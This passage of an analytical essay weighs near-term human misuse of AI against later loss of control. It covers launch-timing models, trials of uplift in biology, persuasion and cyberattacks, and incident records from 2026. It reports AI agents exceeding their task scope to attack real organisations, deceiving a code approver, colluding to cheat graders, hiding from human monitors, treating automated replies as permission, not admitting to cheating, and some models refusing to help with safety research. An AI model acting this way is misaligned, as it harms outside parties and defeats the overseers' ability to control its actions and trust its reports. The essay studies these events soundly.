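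Rivalry makes this worse. A government that feared destruction in a war would count that threat as well as the threat to humanity, so its background hazard would be higher. It might then rationally launch a system that was still much too dangerous from everyone else's point of view.

### Bostrom's 97% threshold

Bostrom uses similar mathematics but asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now living will eventually die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

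Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, then rounding. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007).

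If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. But the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average person's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be about 33%.

The threshold also reflects only the interests of people alive today, because Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Someone who cares about those generations could reject a 97% risk, or even a 1% risk, without disputing any of his figures. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely.

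The 97% figure is not his advice about when to launch, because waiting might make the launch safer. In the version of his model that allows for this, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* is again the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

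With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a best delay of zero if research reduces the risk by 1% a year, because people would die faster than the risk fell. At 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90%, it is less than two years, because research soon removes nearly all of the risk.

Bostrom's model allows launching at a much higher risk than Binder's does. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, compared with about 0.9% in the example above. Most of the difference comes from how the models define the harm from waiting. In Binder's model, the harm is the chance that humanity goes extinct in the meantime, while in Bostrom's it is the deaths of individual people, mostly from ordinary causes, at 2.5% a year.

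Bostrom recommends longer delays if people care less about years far in the future, or if they value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system, so in many cases he favours moving quickly to a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

Bostrom would keep that pause fairly short, partly because of the dangers of human control. Systems that fall just short of general human ability might help people make new bioweapons, run swarms of drones or start a major war. Delaying superintelligence means the world lives with those systems for longer. He doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research underground or into the military.

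### Inputs nobody has measured

The models show that faster progress can reduce state risk, but that the same reasoning doesn't apply to transition risk. Knowing which period of AI's development is more dangerous would require figures that nobody has.

Nearly every argument for delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Delay would then make sense as long as it added less than one percentage point a year of other existential risk. Natural disasters, at about 0.0001% a year, are far below that limit, but new technologies might approach it. He called his estimates very uncertain.

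Gan's scenario assumes far more benefit from safety research. If a leading company devoted all its computing power to safety, the hazard from a model of given capability would halve about every three months. Gan took the underlying judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's example, the chance of losing control is 75% if companies develop superhuman AI at full speed over 18 months. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

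This matters for rules that governments might adopt soon. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting the existential risk from each company to 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at that limit for 30 months would run a cumulative risk of about 26%. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the risk that a similar limit allows, unless research made it safer. If research proved less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no company could keep to the limit without falling more than a year behind schedule.

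Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI either, or the chance that the first superintelligence would escape control, or how much risk would remain if it didn't. Nobody knows how long people will stay in control. The yearly hazard from misuse is also hard to estimate because, although people are already misusing AI, catastrophes are so rare that there is almost nothing to count. Researchers can divide that hazard into parts, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how likely each would be to succeed. Experiments can test how much AI changes the chance of success, but they can't show how many people would try.

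## Experiments on misuse and on unauthorised action

Researchers can test how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success by giving AI to some people and only the internet to others, then comparing what the two groups achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

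### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The AI group could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had a well-equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions on which materials to use or how to proceed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

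Of the five tasks, the three core ones were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

These numbers are too small to show whether AI helps. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut beginners' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

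The AI group did tend to get further. For example, 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. So for beginners using the AI models tested, a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a very large one is unlikely. The gains on individual tasks do not simply multiply together, since the same analysis gives a gain of only about 1.3 times for the whole core sequence.

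AI gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong, which a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and beginners may have become better at using them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had reached a more worrying conclusion. It found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach,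 according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That could be true even if Hong and colleagues are right, because AI might help more beginners complete a single procedure without helping many complete a whole sequence.

Experts may benefit more. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own model, so independent confirmation would be valuable. But its assessment is compatible with the trial, since a group with trained staff and a laboratory can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

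If AI helps experts first, the number of people able to attack will initially grow slowly. The hundredfold increase in risk that Hendrycks and colleagues described would require millions of newcomers to gain the necessary skills, and the evidence for that is weak so far. Forecasters have had to estimate what experiments have not measured, and their estimates for this trial were too high. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the share that did.

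None of these experiments measures the danger from narrow biological tools. One possible safeguard is to leave dangerous data out of their training. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for freely available protein models, but that someone might be able to undo it with further training.

### Persuading people

Persuasion is useful to fraudsters, political parties and would-be dictators, and experiments on it have much clearer results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

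To give people a strong chance of out-persuading AI models, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a control conversation, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, the AI models by about 13 and ordinary people by 4.7. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they improved slightly but were still less persuasive than the AI.

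The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the returning debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing which persuaders had made false claims.

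In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. People had also agreed to these conversations, which lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the researchers paid them. A political campaign would struggle to get that much attention from voters, but a chatbot that somebody talks to every day might get it.

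People could buy several of these models before the study appeared, so this kind of misuse does not require more capable systems. Persuasive AI could also concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to it, its suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions it would argue for. A misaligned AI might use the same persuasive skill on the people who check its work.

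### Simulated attacks on computer networks

AISI also tests whether AI can break into computer networks, using imitation companies with no real people or data. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts.

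A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment that no model had previously beaten, in three of ten.

These networks were easy targets in some respects. Nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

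AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two had solved it by December. The Zero Energy counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that a technical fault cut short.

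| Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

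Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took about 15 hours. It also gives reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a setup error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Unusually, the network also had no cloud services.

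Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

The speed of improvement is evidence about timing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Capability grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. AISI did not know whether the latest jump was a new trend or a single leap.

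The risk of misuse depends heavily on whether criminals can get these models without safeguards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, quotes OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter protections. But AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persisted, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would become free to download between about January and April 2027.

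In AISI's tests of the Astra models, the agent received a goal and then worked alone, so the tests did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A criminal could give an agent the same kind of goal, and an agent that chose its own target would need the same skills. OpenAI accordingly says it must guard against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. High scores on these tests strengthen the case for worrying about both dangers, but they can't show which is greater. To compare the two, researchers also need to know whether agents attack targets that nobody told them to attack.

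### Whether agents stay within their instructions

AISI got unexpected evidence of unauthorised action in July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks. It ran the same cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

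AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI notes that the instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

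He is right that the conditions made the behaviour more likely, and they differ from those in which customers use the models. But the mistaken instructions can't explain all of it, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. A human security tester with no instructions about strangers on the internet would not normally think it acceptable to attack them. AISI had assumed that the models' training made such instructions unnecessary.

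Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used things it had left behind. Another 122 runs might produce a very different count.

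AISI then looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation with imitation internet targets, so that the agents could not reach anyone real. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, and again with the cyber classifiers switched off, AISI tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) when this was outside its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

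Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI clarified the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The difference between 29.2% and 6.3% may partly reflect skill, because a model has to both attempt an attack and succeed in order to complete it. To use invented figures, if two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, and one succeeds in three quarters of its attempts and the other in a sixth, their completion rates will be 30% and about 7%, even though they are equally willing to break the rules. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI found that Astra also took other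 unsanctioned actions more often than the older models. But even if willingness stayed constant, more capable models would do more damage when they went outside their instructions.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's technical report, adds that some runs ended before the model could finish, so longer tests might have produced higher rates, and that the GPT-5.5 figures come from a smaller sample. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. This could have raised the measured rate of attacks if the model thought nobody could get hurt, or lowered it if the model thought it was being watched.

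By contrast, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra was much less likely to take potentially destructive actions in simulated workplaces. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

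Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for one particular failure under conditions that made it likely, while OpenAI also tested more ordinary work. Astra might have learned in training to respect boundaries in familiar situations without becoming reliable in unfamiliar ones. If so, it could score well on average and still fail in the cases that matter most for loss of control.

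Less serious rule-breaking is common. AISI defines "cheating" as any out-of-scope or prohibited action that a model takes to achieve its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, and the models did not reliably admit it when researchers asked.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. This fits AISI's explanation that the agent in the July incident was trying to complete the task it had been given. The agent's behaviour resembles one part of the argument for loss of control, in which an AI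 overrides people's wishes because that helps it reach a goal, but the tests have not shown a model pursuing power for a long-term goal of its own.

### From test results to timing

In December 2025, AISI published a review of two years of testing. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that none of the models AISI had tested by then had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, agents in AISI's tests were trying to deceive real people. This is some evidence that failures of control become more serious as AI becomes more capable, which people who expect the greater danger later would predict. But AISI had started using different tests, so the comparison of three OpenAI models in the same simulation is better evidence than this comparison of dates.

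Safeguards against misuse improved over some of the same period. The December review found that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The experts still found one for every system they tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that worked even against the best-defended systems. Better safeguards may therefore delay misuse more than they prevent it, especially once a comparable open-weight model is available.

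To turn any of these results into a yearly risk, we would need to know how often the test conditions occur in real life. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 criminal groups want to use a model to attack well-protected companies. If safeguards stop 99% of them and one in five of the rest succeeds, there will be two successful attacks. If the groups can all download an equally capable model without safeguards, there will be 200, even though the test score would be the same in both cases.

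The same problem arises with unauthorised action. After its models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. All four occurred in tests from one outside partner, in which a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Most of the other transcripts presumably didn't offer such an opportunity, so the rate of four in 9.2 million doesn't show how often models misbehave when they have one. Even a very rare failure could become frequent if companies ran enough agents. At one failure per million tasks, for example, 50 million tasks a day would produce 50 failures a day.

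Tests are most useful for judging timing when researchers repeat them under the same conditions with each new generation of models. Researchers have begun to do this in cyber security, and their results show both the models' skill and their unauthorised attacks increasing over a few months in 2026. The best measurement of how much AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory is still a single trial of models from mid-2025, so nobody can yet say how quickly that danger is growing.

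## What has happened in the real world

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic caught hackers using its Claude models to run a spying campaign, which *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes to a group backed by the Chinese state. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Those who think AI is more dangerous now can point to the record of human misuse, which includes the spying campaign, while those who think the greater danger comes later can point to the record of AI acting without permission, which includes the attack on Hugging Face. It therefore matters how complete these records are and how much harm they contain.

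### What people have done with AI

The methods of the 2025 campaign spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the same methods among every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the people involved often supervised the operations rather than carrying them out themselves.

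One operation, which Anthropic considers Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The same hackers took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another criminal broke into a software company and copied data from thousands of the organisations that used its product.

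Some of the attackers had few resources. A French-speaking activist working alone took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations included two undergraduates. Anthropic thinks campaigns like the activist's would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, these campaigns support the premise that a person who wants to do harm needs AI only for the skills they lack.

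But Anthropic acknowledges that people were stealing data long before they had AI. The harm people do while using AI is therefore larger than the harm AI adds. Suppose a gang steals ten million records with AI and would have stolen eight million without it. AI then accounts for only two million. Nobody knows the real figures. By contrast, when an AI agent attacks a company that nobody meant to attack, almost all of the harm is due to AI.

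Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. Weaker models were enough for the thefts described above, so this kind of harm doesn't require the most capable systems. People also tried to use Claude for state surveillance, weapons software and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic says it shut these efforts down, so they are better evidence of what people want to do with AI than of what people can achieve with it.

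Victims and regulators have since reported other attacks. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a breach in which an AI agent allegedly went from a successful login to accessing personal data. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, announced on 30 October 2026 that an outsider using AI agents had obtained customers' names and email addresses. The company had found no sign that the attacker reached its investigation files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*.

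*Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent searching for passwords to its cloud computing account, and that related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. An agent can work unsupervised and still be working for a criminal, so we can't tell from the word "autonomous" whether an attack is a case of people misusing AI or of AI acting outside human control.

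### How much misuse goes uncounted

Anthropic's case studies can't show how common misuse is, because the company selected them for being notable and new. It has published one broader count, of the 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. About two thirds of those accounts were used to write malware with AI, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

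The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of harm, since a ban might end anything from a teenager's experiment to a spying campaign. It also excludes people Anthropic failed to notice and those who used another company's model. No provider monitors people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The total could therefore rise because Anthropic got better at catching people, or fall because attackers switched to other models.

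Fraud and deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) are even harder to count, because any total depends on what victims notice and report. A person who loses money to a scam often can't tell whether AI wrote the messages, and a person in a fake sexual image may not want to report it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news articles. It classes an event as an incident if AI has caused harm, and as a hazard if AI plausibly could. Its entries include machine-written explanations of why each event qualifies. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is classed as an incident because several developers reported losses. Its *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is classed as a hazard because no harm had occurred yet.

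This distinction is sensible, but it makes the totals hard to use in arguments about timing. The monitor depends on what journalists cover, and they will report one spectacular breach while ignoring many similar scams. An incident can also be either a crime or a malfunction, so a rising total would not show whether people or AI had caused the increase.

### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cyber security tasks, the agents began to cooperate in ways the company had not authorised. From 7 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. Greenblatt (2026), who helped to investigate, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on all the tasks within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their answers. The attack on Hugging Face grew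 out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

Much of this account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation makes the July attack the best-documented case of its kind, though six days is a short time to study more than a thousand agents.

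The damage was modest for an attack on this scale. The agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve data to Hugging Face's users, according to *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide). *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that they also accessed four other public services. They seem to have been pursuing better scores rather than money or power.

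OpenAI had warnings. According to a timeline from OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June and overloaded it so badly that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI had rebuilt the system with tighter controls by 8 July, but the agents got back onto the internet that day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

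OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and it now monitors all of that activity for misaligned behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, also reports a possible explanation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He suspects that automated graders in earlier training rewarded cheating they failed to notice, which made the models more likely to cheat again. If he is right, the attack is an example of what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, training producing a goal that nobody chose. It may also be a fault that developers can fix with better graders.

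### Breaches at other companies, and more at OpenAI

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also acknowledged that their models got into real computer systems without authorisation. Tom's Guide reports that all three traced the problem to tests connected to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 outside systems, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September and then carried out the review of 9.2 million transcripts described earlier.

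Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. The Information, a technology news site, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta blamed Irregular, an outside testing firm, for accidentally giving the model internet access. Meta has not named the affected company or explained what the model changed, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was.

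Most of the known incidents involve OpenAI. In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) described an agent that got past the controls on a statistics website run for Australia's public health insurance system and reached non-public files. There was no sign that these included patient records. Later that month, CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reported that the company's agents had also accessed data from U.S. government websites. OpenAI then paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

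Forlini describes four more cases from June that OpenAI added to its disclosures page in October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. The model's written reasoning shows that it repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, then carried on. In another, on 26 June, a model used somebody else's cryptocurrency to make a payment needed for its task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

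Some agents also resisted attempts to stop them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. They exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Independent researchers made this public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

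### How the incidents are counted

Several organisations now count unauthorised actions by AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in company publications, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR included only the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating from its own tests, so the list is better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it.

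The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and METR believes that most of the 24 published cases happened in real use. This weakens the objection that agents misbehave only when researchers provoke them. But 21 of the 24 cases come from Anthropic's publications and only three from OpenAI's. The difference probably reflects how much each company had published by then more than whose models behave worse, since a company that disclosed nothing would have no published cases, however its models behaved.

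Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, keeps a larger list. By 30 October 2026 it had found 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the reports fully disclosed the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Without those details, nobody can tell whether more capable models cause worse incidents.

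The highest count of incidents comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents" when he sued. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has separately warned more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them.

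| Source | What it counts | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accounts banned for cyber misuse in one year | 832 | Covers one company's models and only the users it caught |
| METR | Agents clearly acting against a user's intention | 44 | Relies on what companies notice and publish |
| Manifold, in IT Brew | Public reports of harm that an agent's operator did not intend | 59 | Most reports omit the cause |
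| OpenAI's page, in Forlini | Incidents that OpenAI describes in detail | 19 | OpenAI decides what to include |
| California, in CNA | "Known incidents" at OpenAI | 80 | One side's claim in a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's warnings, in TechSpot | Organisations notified by 26 September 2026 | Over 100 | One incident can affect many organisations |

Some of these totals overlap, so they must not be added together. The July attack alone could appear in each of the last four.

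### Comparing the two records

People have probably caused more incidents, although no source counts both kinds in the same way. If only one in ten of the accounts Anthropic banned had harmed somebody, that would still be about 83 harmful users in one year, at one company and in one field of crime. Manifold found 59 incidents of unintended harm across all companies in a slightly longer period. Counting fraud and deepfakes would widen the gap.

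The difference in severity is clearer. People using AI stole millions of payment card records and tried to extort money from their victims. The agents mostly broke into systems, copied files or left problems that others had to fix. Perhaps the worst direct losses they caused were the files and databases that GPT-5.6 deleted while developers were using it for ordinary work. So the claim that people have caused far more recorded harm is well supported, though they would have caused some of it without AI.

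The most serious harms now before the courts are hard to place in either record. CNA reports that eight American states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. More than 30 other lawsuits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The courts have not yet decided whether the chatbot contributed to any of these harms. If it did, a person did the harm, encouraged by a product meant for harmless conversation. Such cases would probably fall outside METR's catalogue, because a chatbot that goes along with a user is not acting against that user's intentions.

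Attacks by people using AI and incidents involving AI agents both got worse in 2026. Lone activists and students were using methods that had been associated with a state-backed group less than a year earlier, in 2025. Agent incidents went from cheating on tests to a coordinated attack on another company. Because both kinds of harm grew, the record doesn't favour either camp.

It is also too early to say whether the failures have slowed since July. Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October took place in May or June. The gap afterwards could mean that OpenAI's new safeguards work, or that it hasn't found the later incidents yet. In Manifold's list, the median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days. If that delay is typical, more than half of the incidents after 21 August would still have been undisclosed on 30 October.

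### Whether people can still stop it

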